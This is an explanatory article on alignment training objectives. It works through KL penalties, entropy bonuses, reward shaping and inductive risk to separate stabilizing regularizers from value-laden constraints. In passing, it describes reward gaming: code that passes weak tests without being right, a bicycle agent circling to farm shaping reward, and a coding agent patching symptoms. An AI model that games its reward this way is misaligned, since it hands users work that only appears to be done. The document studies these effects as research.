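# How to tell stabilizing regularizers from value-laden constraints in alignment training

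## What a training objective contains besides the reward

Alignment training shapes how a language model behaves after it has learned to predict text. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a score, called the reward, and an optimizer changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Engineers also give the optimizer other terms and settings. Many of these are called regularizers, a loose word for anything that keeps an optimizer from fitting its target too closely. Some regularizers only keep the arithmetic of training stable. Others change which responses the finished model favors, and so depend on someone's judgment of what good behavior is. Both kinds look the same in a configuration file, where each appears as a name followed by a number.

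### Policies, rewards, RLHF and RLVR

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Reinforcement learning researchers call this assignment a policy and write it π(y|x), the probability of response y to prompt x. Training moves probability from some responses to others.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes three stages. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations by human labelers, using about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, on the rankings. The reward model gives each response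 a single score. The difference between two scores gives the log odds that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring response, so a difference of 1 means a preference about 73 percent of the time. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, with no new labels, to train the fine-tuned model to write responses that the reward model scored higher.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, describes a reward of 10 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for anything else. Proof checkers and unit tests for code can also provide the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the main advantage of RLVR is that it avoids reward-model error, but notes that a response can still pass the check without being right, as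 when code exploits a weak set of tests.

The optimizer works on a proxy reward because the designers cannot compute the true reward, which is the one they want. It is easy to see that choosing a proxy involves value judgments. The InstructGPT researchers, for example, prioritized helpfulness to the user during training but asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, and they openly discuss this as a choice between competing criteria. Such choices are easier to miss in the other parts of the objective.

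### One objective, part by part

With the common parts all present, the objective of a training run looks like this:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + c · H(π) − (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

The optimizer searches for the parameters θ that maximize J. From left to right, the terms are the average reward, the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and weight decay. Engineers choose the coefficients β, c and λ. Training also uses a limit on the size of each update and a rule for when to stop, which are not in the formula. Real runs rarely match this template exactly. For instance, InstructGPT's objective has an extra term that rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining text.

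The KL penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, π_ref, which is a frozen model, often the supervised fine-tuned one. Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures the distance:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Suppose a question about medication has only two possible replies, a bare answer and an answer with a warning. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives the bare answer 0.9 and the warning 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or 0.368 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be zero if the two policies agreed. The divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies in the formula gives a different value, 0.511. In practice there are far too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the divergence by sampling responses from the policy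 and averaging ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a short program for this estimate.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe β as setting how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference. With β at 0.1, the move from even odds to nine in ten costs 0.037 units of reward. The move shifts 0.4 of the probability onto the bare answer, so it raises the objective only if the reward for the bare answer exceeds the reward for the warning by more than 0.092. (Many recent RLVR recipes set β to zero.)

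Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) · ln π(y)

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability across its possible replies. With two replies, the entropy is 0.693 nats at even odds, 0.325 at a nine-to-one split, and zero when one reply is certain. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of this number to the objective, usually to keep the policy exploring. The tutorial *rlhf gpt2* (2025) explains that without a bonus, a policy tends to settle on the first good action it finds and may get stuck there.

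Entropy does not depend on which reply is more likely, so a policy that gave the warning a probability of 0.9 and the bare answer 0.1 would also have an entropy of 0.325. KL divergence does depend on this, because it compares the policy's probabilities with the reference policy's. If the reference policy had given the warning 0.9 and the bare answer 0.1, a policy with those probabilities reversed would have a divergence of 1.76 instead of 0.368. KL divergence equals −H(π) − Σ π(y) · ln π_ref(y), so every KL penalty with coefficient β contains an entropy bonus with the same coefficient, plus a term that favors replies with high probability under the reference policy.

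Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each update. For plain gradient descent this is the same as a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, which is how it appears in the formula.

The limit on update size compares the policy with a recent version of itself. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in early RLHF work, tracks the ratio between a response's new probability and its probability at the start of the current batch. Lambert explains that once this ratio passes 1 + ε or 1 − ε in the direction the reward favors, the gradient for that response drops to zero. If ε is 0.2, a favored response that starts at 10 percent gets no further push after it passes 12 percent. But the next batch starts from the new probability, so ten batches could raise it to 62 percent. This clipping therefore limits how much the policy changes per batch but not its total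 drift, which the KL penalty controls as long as the reference policy stays fixed.

Early stopping means ending a training run before the optimizer has finished, or keeping a checkpoint from partway through, usually because a separately measured score has peaked. *Tulu 3* tested a checkpoint of its 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and kept the one with the best overall performance on a mathematics benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark.

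### Penalties and constraints

A penalty is a weighted term in the objective, so any amount of the penalized quantity is acceptable if the reward rises enough to offset the penalty. A constraint is a stated limit that the solution must meet, such as "at most 1 percent of responses reveal personal data", and no gain in reward makes up for violating it.

Writers on RLHF use "penalty" and "constraint" loosely. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) subtract β times a log-ratio from the reward, which is a penalty, but they call it a "KL constraint". Some of their runs came close to a constraint, because they chose a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β so that the divergence moved toward it. The target was 10 nats for continuing a story in a happy tone and 6 for continuing it with vivid description. At each update, the controller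 multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e, where e is the relative distance from the target, capped at 0.2 in either direction. If the divergence stays at twice the target, β grows by 2 percent per update and doubles in 35 updates.

The controller adjusted β to reach a target divergence because runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. This reason had little to do with the model's behavior. Nobody claimed that a model at 11 nats would be unacceptable, and the controller also lowered β when the divergence fell below the target, which an upper limit would not require. So a term can have a numerical target, and a mechanism for reaching it, without protecting anything that must not be traded away.

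### Where the terms came from

The penalty for diverging from a pretrained model goes back to *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), which trained recurrent networks to write melodies and generate descriptions of molecules. A network trained only on data wrote music that wandered, while rewards based on music theory covered only part of what makes a melody pleasing. *Sequence Tutor* combined the two by keeping a frozen copy of the data-trained network and maximizing reward minus the KL divergence from that copy. The paper notes that this objective also produces an entropy term.

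Jaques and colleagues took the method from KL control, a branch of stochastic optimal control, where researchers had already used the formula for other purposes by choosing different references. Ψ-learning used the policy from the previous iteration, so the KL term discourages large updates. G-learning used a uniform distribution over actions to counter inflated estimates of their value, which makes the penalty equivalent to an entropy bonus up to a constant. When the reference is a trained model, the term preserves what that model learned from data.

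Ziegler and colleagues applied this last version to language models in the first RLHF work of its kind, using a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. The choice of reference model matters as much as the coefficient. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with a KL penalty at β = 0.001, replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Although the term is written as an ordinary KL penalty, it discourages rapid drift within each 400-step window and does not directly penalize the distance between the first model and the last.

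Constraints come from a separate tradition, in control theory and safe reinforcement learning. These fields use the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), a decision problem in which the goal is to maximize reward while keeping one or more separately measured costs within limits. Bista's general textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds costs and constraints to the usual vocabulary of states, actions and rewards. The controller for β connects the two traditions. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that researchers in constrained reinforcement learning made the link to control explicit in 2020, when they used PID controllers, the standard feedback devices in industry, to adjust the weight of a penalty.

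### A coefficient cut in half

Suppose the reward is climbing too slowly in an RLHF run, so an engineer lowers the KL coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.05. The reward then climbs faster, and the engineer logs the change as "KL coefficient tuned for speed". A week later, a reviewer asks whether the people responsible for the model's behavior should have approved the change, and nobody on the team knows.

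The reviewer has some reason for concern. In the medication example, the penalty for raising the probability of omitting a warning from 50% to 90% falls from 0.037 to 0.018, so a reward gap half as large is now enough to make warnings that rare. If the reward model slightly undervalues warnings, the old setting masked more of that error than the new one does. The configuration file doesn't show whether the team ever relied on that masking.

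Ziegler and colleagues list several purposes for their KL term. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the story-continuation tasks it was also part of the task itself, because they asked labelers to judge style and relied on the KL term for coherence and topicality. Halving β, the term's coefficient, would have loosened an exploration setting, a guard against measurement error and a standard of writing quality at once.

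Published results cannot settle the matter for a new run either. *Tulu 3* reports training with a range of β values and finding that lower values let the policy drift further, which typically brought lower average scores across its evaluations. The paper calls this overoptimization, in which proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In one set of runs, though, the run with the largest divergence had the highest average score. On two mathematics datasets, lowering β did not reliably raise even the reward.

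What the team lacks is a record of what the coefficient was for. Three categories make it possible to write one.

- A stabilizer affects how well or how fast the optimizer solves the stated problem, and is not meant to affect which solution is best. Subtracting a baseline from the reward is a clean case. Lambert shows that a baseline which depends only on the prompt makes the gradient less noisy and leaves its expected value unchanged.
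- A preference term changes which behavior is best, and the optimizer may trade it against reward. In training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, because earlier models mixed English and Chinese in their reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this slightly lowered performance. The developers kept it because people find the result easier to read.
- A requirement is a condition on behavior, with a stated level, that must hold whatever the reward. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. The policy they have in mind gives every response with a curse a probability of zero and leaves the others in their original proportions.

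Preference terms and requirements are both value-laden because someone has to decide which outcomes or errors matter, and to whom. A stabilizer should not require such a decision, but a setting that engineers add for stability may still change behavior.

A term's category depends on its role in a particular run, which its name and subject matter don't reliably indicate. Safety, for example, can enter as a preference term. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and used its output as the reward on safety-related prompts. This gives the optimizer a score to raise but sets no explicit limit on the finished model's rate of unsafe responses.

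## Tests for deciding what a term does

A team that inherits an unexplained coefficient can work out its category by asking five questions about it.

1. Does the term change the best solution, or only the route to it?
2. If engineers fade the term to zero late in training, does behavior stay put?
3. If they swap the object that the term refers to, such as a reference model or a threshold, does the preferred behavior change?
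4. Is there a level at which someone affected by the model could say that it fails?
5. If engineers removed the term, would they need to tell anyone?

A team can sometimes settle the first question with mathematics, and extra training runs can help with the next two. The last two take only a conversation, so a team short of compute may want to start with them. Each test can miss something, so one answer is rarely enough to classify a term.

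### The best solution and the route to it

If a term doesn't change the best solution, it can affect only how training gets there, which is the job of a stabilizer. The best solution here is the policy that would maximize the objective if the optimizer had unlimited time and never got stuck. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes a similar distinction between numbers in a configuration file: a step size affects how well the optimizer solves a problem, while a penalty coefficient affects which problem it solves.

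For most terms nobody can compute the best policy, let alone compare two of them. Potential-based reward shaping is a rare case with a proof. Shaping means giving the learner extra rewards along the way, because the real reward may come only at the end of a long task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that designers can do this without changing the optimal policy if each extra reward is a difference in potential:

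F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step and s′ is the state after it. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The potential Φ can be any function of the state, though designers usually choose an estimate of how promising the state is. The discount factor γ is the weight on a reward that arrives one step later.

Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug in two ways. Repairing the faulty function earns a reward of 10, and patching the symptom earns 8. Each route passes through one intermediate state, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The designers guess badly and give the half-finished patch a potential of 6 and the half-finished repair a potential of 1. The start and end states have a potential of 0.

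| | Repair | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 10 | 8 |
| Shaping on the first step | +1 | +6 |
| Shaping on the second step | −1 | −6 |
| Total with shaping | 10 | 8 |
| Total with a plain bonus of 3 for patching | 10 | 11 |

The agent gains 6 by starting the patch and loses 6 by finishing it, so repair still scores 2 more than patching. The agent keeps the plain bonus, so with that bonus patching scores 1 more than repair.

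Over a route of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). Every route has the same start, so only the potential at the end can change the ranking. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that tasks of finite length therefore need a potential of zero in every final state. If the designers had given the patched program a final potential of 3, the patch would have totaled 11, the same as with the bonus.

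In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the general proof in a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q produces the defining equation of the shaped problem, so the shaped value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action in each state stays the best. The identity also holds for non-optimal policies, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

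Klassen's slides also show how a more obvious kind of shaping fails. An agent on a bicycle loses 1 for every move and gains 100 at the goal, and its designers add 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward now gains 2 and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 from every round trip and does better by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a real case in 1998, in which their agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. If the extra 3 comes from a potential, a move back also subtracts 3, for a total loss of 4, and a round trip loses 2, as it did before shaping.

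Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy even when the potential is a bad one. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress scores as the potential. They tried four potentials on a problem with three states. One was deliberately adversarial, with values 10 to 20 times the size of the base reward. It moved the value of the starting state from 0.9 to −5.05 but did not change the optimal policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains that shaping has the same effect on a learner's updates as starting from different estimates of Q.

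Few terms in alignment training have this guarantee. Ng and colleagues showed that any other added reward may make a previously suboptimal policy optimal, unless the designers know more about the environment. Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once can change which route it takes (*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, 2026). The KL penalty also changes the optimum, because any positive β anchors the policy to the base model (*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

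The theorem describes the optimum, but real training runs stop before they reach it. Hounwanou and colleagues say that a poor potential can slow learning, and with a fixed training budget, slower learning produces a different finished model. If the coding agent's training ended early, the agent might still be patching symptoms because it found the reward of 6 first. The shaping term would then have determined the behavior users got, even though the theorem still held.

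### Fading the term out

Once training has settled, engineers should usually be able to remove a stabilizer without changing what the model does. If they remove a term that was holding some behavior in place against the reward, that behavior will start to drift. To test which kind of term they have, engineers can continue training twice from the same late checkpoint, once with the term's coefficient fading to zero and once with it unchanged. They need the second run for comparison because further training changes behavior anyway.

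*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, phases out its KL penalty during training. The coefficient starts at 0.005, drops to 0.001 at step 40 and reaches zero at step 80. Without any penalty, the entropy of a Gemma 4 E4B model fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. With the schedule, entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy kept improving well past the checkpoint at which the run without a penalty had leveled off. The developers wanted the penalty for early exploration and planned to finish without it, which is strong evidence that they used it as a stabilizer. However, their plots track only accuracy, agreement among sampled answers, and entropy, so a model that had become more willing to write queries that delete data could produce the same curves.

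A late fade-out also misses effects that became permanent early on. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019) reports that weight decay applied only in the first epochs (passes through the data) had the same effect on generalization as weight decay throughout, while weight decay applied only near the end had little effect. An engineer who faded it out late would see no change and might conclude that it had never mattered. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) calls these early stages critical periods. Detecting these effects requires a new run that leaves the term out from the first step, which can be expensive.

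A short test can also miss slow drift. Suppose the share of replies with a medication warning falls by half a percentage point every 100 steps after engineers remove the term. Over 200 steps, the share would drop by one point. With 1,000 sampled replies and a rate near 50 percent, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the engineers would probably not detect the drop.

### Swapping what the term refers to

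Some terms contain an object that someone chose. If a different object would change which behavior scores best, the term partly specifies how the model should behave, and the choice of object deserves as much scrutiny as the coefficient.

The medication example shows the effect. With β at 0.1 and a reference that gave the warning half the time, a policy that omitted the warning nine times in ten beat the reference once the reward gap exceeded 0.092. If the reference instead gives the warning nine times in ten, the same policy beats it only when the gap exceeds 0.22. With the same β and a reward gap of 0.15 in both cases, the best policy mostly omits the warning under the first reference and mostly includes it under the second.

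The result is different when the reference is a recent copy of the policy, as in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero. Nobody chose that copy for its conduct, and replacing it with a slightly older one should barely change where training ends up. Changing a threshold can also show what a term does. Raising PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.3 mostly changes the size of the training steps, while raising a limit on leaks of personal data from 1 percent of responses to 2 percent changes which models are acceptable.

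Swapping the reference model can hide a term's effect or produce a misleading one. Two models from the same family may agree on everything the team measures, so swapping them shows no effect even though a third model would have shown one. A very different model can make the penalty so large that training becomes unstable, which changes behavior for purely numerical reasons. The test also can't be used on terms that have nothing to swap, such as an entropy bonus, which still changes the best policy by rewarding spread.

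### Failure levels and people to tell

The remaining tests concern the people affected by a model. A requirement needs a level that people can interpret. A person whose address appears in a model's output can point to a limit of 1 percent and argue that the model exceeds it or that the limit is too high. According to Ramirez and colleagues, the main advantage of a stated level is that it is a true-or-false claim about the model, which people can check, report and contest.

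The question has to be about the behavior the term protects, since the term's units may hide that behavior. For example, a patient might well have an opinion on how often the model omits a warning, but not on a divergence of 0.368 nats. If the KL penalty keeps warnings frequent, it is acting as an unwritten requirement.

If a team has asked only its own engineers, failing to find a level proves little. The opposite error is also possible. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a hard limit can be sharper than the problem warrants for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. Warmth of tone is probably an example, since people can want more or less of it without there being a point at which the model fails.

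Another test is to ask who would need to know if the term were removed, which can reveal dependencies that no experiment on the model would show. A safety team may have skipped some evaluations because it assumed the policy would stay close to a reference that had already been tested. A product team may have promised customers a style that depends on the term. Ramirez and colleagues warn that lowering a penalty coefficient can relax a requirement while it "passes for hyperparameter tuning", so teams that relied on the old value have no reason to check whether the change affects them.

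However, the answer depends on who is asked. An engineer who doesn't know about the safety team's assumption will honestly say that nobody needs to be told. The reason for telling someone also matters. The infrastructure team might want to know that the reference model no longer takes up memory, but that reason has nothing to do with values.

### How a technical choice comes to carry a value judgment

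Philosophers of science have argued about technical choices of this kind for decades under the name of inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would require much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

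A little decision theory makes this exact. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, L the loss from accepting it if it is false, and G the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected loss of (1 − p)L and rejecting has one of pG, so accepting is better when

p > L / (L + G)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two losses are equal and 0.99 if a false acceptance is 99 times worse. The data help estimate p, but they do not determine L or G.

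One reply is that scientists should report the probability and let others decide. Rudner answers that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, says that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends a strengthened version of its conclusion.

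Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* extends the point from accepting a final hypothesis to choices made earlier in the research. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, kept a fourth as a control, and examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of researchers re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about the cancer rates. Too many missed tumors make dioxin look safer than it is and lead to weak regulation, while too many false alarms lead to needless regulation. Someone labeling an ambiguous slide has to decide which mistake to avoid more carefully, and that means weighing health against economic cost.

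Setting β can be a choice of the same kind. A team that lowers it acts on the hypothesis that the reward model's scores remain accurate further from the reference policy. If the hypothesis is false, the model may stop giving warnings that patients need. If the team wrongly rejects it and keeps β high, users miss out on improvements. The relative severity of these losses differs between a model that discusses medication and one that writes limericks, so the same evidence about the reward model can justify different settings of β. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) makes a related argument about classifiers that sort patients by disease, and describes their training as minimizing the inductive risk of their intended uses.

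Douglas thinks values play little or no part in a choice when there is hardly any uncertainty, or when nobody could foresee the consequences of a mistake. Subtracting a prompt-only baseline from the reward fits the first case well.

### Whether every term carries values, or only the reward

Some philosophers would say that there is no neutrality for the tests to detect. A large network can fit its training signal in many ways, and every setting, including weight decay and the random seed, helps select one. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson makes the general argument that any finite body of data is compatible with many conclusions, so a learning algorithm needs assumptions that the data do not supply. Johnson argues that engineers cannot choose these assumptions on purely epistemic grounds, which concern only truth and accuracy, because social and political considerations enter into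 the justification. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reaches a similar view from the engineer's side, calling technical choices value-laden because they tend to promote characteristics that the builders find desirable.

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, replies that the existence of many possible solutions does not by itself show that values determined the choice. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues designed a network for reading handwritten digits around the assumption that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others. They had many alternatives, but they chose this one because of a belief about images. Sterkenburg does not conclude that algorithms are free of values. The designers also made choices for computational convenience, and someone had decided that reading zip codes was worth automating.

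Sterkenburg also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Zina Ward: values can be among the causes or effects of a choice, or they can be reasons for it. Practically everything in a training run is value-laden in the causal sense, so that sense doesn't help a team decide which changes need approval. A choice is value-laden in the sense that matters for review if a judgment about outcomes motivates it or would be needed to justify it. A random seed changes the finished model, but nobody prefers seed 17 to seed 18 because of the behavior it will produce. If a team trains with five seeds and keeps the model whose answers it likes best, however, it is choosing a seed based on a preference about behavior.

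The objection is partly right, because calling a term a stabilizer is a claim about its known effects, which a new measurement can overturn. Once a team learns that a learning rate makes the model less likely to give warnings, the team can no longer treat that rate as only a matter of training speed.

Terms outside the reward can also involve values, because real runs optimize a proxy and the other terms affect how much of the proxy's error ends up in the finished model. Many engineers instead hold that values belong in the reward and that everything else is tuning. They would be right if the reward and the optimizer were perfect, since the only reason to include another term would then be to reach the optimum sooner. Johnson rejects a similar attempt to confine values to the data and the decisions that follow from an algorithm's output, because it leaves out the design choices in between.

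What counts as part of "the reward" also depends partly on how engineers write the objective. If values can enter through the reward, they can also enter through a number subtracted from it, such as the KL term that Ziegler and colleagues subtracted. Ramirez and colleagues describe how this could happen with a fixed penalty on unsafe responses. A model that was supposed to produce none may produce a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, even though nobody stated that trade-off.

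### One formula, different categories

Terms cannot be classified once and for all by their formulas. A term's effect on training can reverse with the dataset, so its formula alone does not determine what it does to behavior. In *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, the developers added an entropy bonus to the training of a model with 3 billion parameters. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained on mathematics problems alone, but rose far too high with the same coefficient on a mixture of mathematics and code. The developers found it simpler to adjust the upper clipping limit by hand.

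A penalty's purpose can also change from one run to another. In *ReToolSQL*, the KL penalty keeps a query-writing model exploring for its first 80 steps, and the developers then remove it. In the medication run, a penalty with the same formula may be the main reason the model still gives warnings. If so, fading it out would let warnings decline, a different reference would change how common they are, and a patient could say what rate of warnings is too low. The penalty would then be standing in for a requirement, rather than acting as a stabilizer as it does in *ReToolSQL*. A team that copies the *ReToolSQL* recipe for an agent with permission to delete records should therefore run the tests again, even if it doesn't change any coefficients.

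## What a KL penalty to a reference model commits to

A team may add a KL penalty only to keep training steady, but the penalty also changes which policy is best. That policy has an exact formula, so the team can calculate before training what a given reference model and penalty weight β will favor. The formula applies to the objective as written, but training code sometimes optimizes something different, and one implementation doesn't penalize departure from the reference at all.

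### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus the penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, attaches a Lagrange multiplier λ to this condition and sets the derivative for each response to zero:

r(y) − β · [ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] − λ = 0

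Solving for the logarithm gives r(y)/β − (λ + β)/β. The second part is the same for every response, so it only scales all the probabilities together. Taking exponentials, and choosing the scale that makes the probabilities add up to 1, gives the best policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The best policy's probability for each response y is the reference probability π_ref(y) times exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward, divided by Z, the sum of these products over all responses. Lambert calls this policy the reward-tilted reference. Fan also shows that it is the only optimum, because the objective is strictly concave.

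Z cancels when we compare two responses, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose the reference policy responds to a medication question with a bare answer 90 percent of the time and a warning 10 percent. The reward model scores the bare answer 0 and the warning 1. The table shows how often the best policy gives the warning, with a second column for a reference that is evenly split between the two responses.

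| β | exp(1/β) | Warnings, reference at 10% | Warnings, reference at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 73% |
| 0.455 | 9 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 86% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 99.995% |

At β = 1, a perfect optimizer would produce a model that omits the warning 77 percent of the time, even though the reward is higher for the reply that includes it. The two replies are equally likely when β = 1/ln 9, or about 0.455, because exp(1/β) then equals the reference's odds of 9 to 1 against the warning. Below that value, the reply with the warning is more likely.

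*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* suggests replacing β, which is hard to interpret, with the success rate that it implies. For rewards of 0 and 1 the conversion follows from the odds formula. If the reference succeeds at rate A and the team wants rate μ, then

1/β = ln(μ / (1 − μ)) − ln(A / (1 − A))

Raising the warning rate from 10 percent to 95 percent requires a β of about 0.194. The 95 percent figure is much easier to review than the β because a patient could argue with it. But the conversion holds for only one prompt at a time. On a question where the reference gives the warning only 1 percent of the time, the same β yields warnings 63 percent of the time. A single β therefore implies different warning rates for different prompts, with the lowest rates where the reference gave the warning least often.

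### The reference as a prior

Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. They introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether the policy is optimal, and set the probability of a yes, given the response, to exp(r/β). Because a probability can't exceed 1, they assume that rewards are never positive. A team can meet this condition by subtracting a constant from every reward, which doesn't change the best policy.

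In the medication example at β = 1, the prior probability of a warning is 10 percent. The evidence favors the warning by a factor of 2.7, which gives a posterior of 23 percent. Korbak and colleagues show that training with a KL penalty amounts to variational inference, a standard method for approximating a posterior by searching a family of simpler distributions for the closest one.

For someone reviewing a training run, this reading is most useful because it separates choosing a target from approximating it. The reference, the reward and β define the target, while the learning rate, batch size and clipping range affect how closely training approaches it. A change to the target needs a justification in terms of behavior. The reviewer can treat a change to the other settings as a stabilizer unless it fails the tests in the previous section.

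The comparison with Bayesian inference has limits. A doctor who starts from a 10 percent chance of disease and then sees a positive test has to use the test's actual error rates to update that estimate. Engineers choose β, which sets the strength of the evidence, and nothing comparable determines its value. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective offers little guidance on choosing such settings. The reference model's 90 percent rate of giving the bare answer is also just a result of its training, and nobody may ever have judged that rate to be right. Calling the reference model a prior makes the rate sound more considered than it is, unless the team would be willing to defend it.

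### An entropy bonus and a second reward

As the first section showed, a KL penalty splits into an entropy bonus and the sum Σ π(y) · ln π_ref(y), both with coefficient β. The sum has the same form as an average reward, so the penalty adds β · ln π_ref(y) to the reward for each reply. With β = 1, the added reward is −0.105 for the bare answer and −2.303 for the warning. The total rewards are then −0.105 and −1.303, so the bare answer now scores higher by 1.2. The entropy bonus spreads the probability out, so the warning still has a probability of 23 percent.

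The reference's values enter through this second reward. If the people who wrote the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning rarely included warnings, the penalty rewards the policy for leaving them out, whether or not anyone on the team wants that. When the reference is nine times as likely to omit a warning as to include one, the extra reward for omitting it is β · ln 9, or about 2.2β. A uniform reference gives every reply the same reward, so *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the penalty in that case as a tool for exploration only.

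A good technical reason for a KL penalty may not justify its pull toward the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and a second model to catch them. Such contests can cycle forever, so the paper adds a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to make each player's objective strongly concave, which its convergence proof requires. The paper's lemma shows that either term alone provides the concavity. The entropy bonus would therefore be enough for the stability argument, and pulling the models toward a reference is a further choice.

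Using a language model as the reference is often sensible because it penalizes gibberish, which an entropy bonus alone rewards as much as variety. But the same KL term favors grammar, staying on topic and omitting warnings. Because β scales all three at once, a team can't adjust it to keep the grammar and drop the omissions.

Lowering β doesn't fully remove the reference's influence either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* considers a toy problem with five possible answers, of which three are correct and earn a reward of 1. The reference gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. As β approaches zero, the best policy gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The wrong answers are gone, but the correct ones keep the proportions they had in the reference. If two bug fixes both pass the tests and the reference usually writes the less readable one, so does the best policy,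 however small β is. At exactly zero the objective no longer distinguishes between them, since every mixture of correct answers earns the same reward. (The paper argues that real networks at low β tend to concentrate on a few correct answers instead, because they can't represent the ideal policy exactly.)

### β as an exchange rate

The best policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio, r/β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so β sets how many units of reward offset one nat of divergence from the reference.

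A team can easily change the penalty's strength by accident, because it depends on the scale of the reward as well as on β. Suppose a team at β = 1 switches from a reward of 1 for a warning to a reward of 10, perhaps to match the convention in *Tulu 3*. The best policy goes from 23 percent warnings to 99.96 percent, although the configuration file still lists β as 1. Retraining the reward model can have the same effect. If the new model's scores are spread twice as widely, the penalty is half as strong as it was. Ziegler and colleagues normalized the reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on samples from the reference, which gives β a stable meaning from one reward model to the next. Anyone who approves a value of β should therefore approve the reward scale too.

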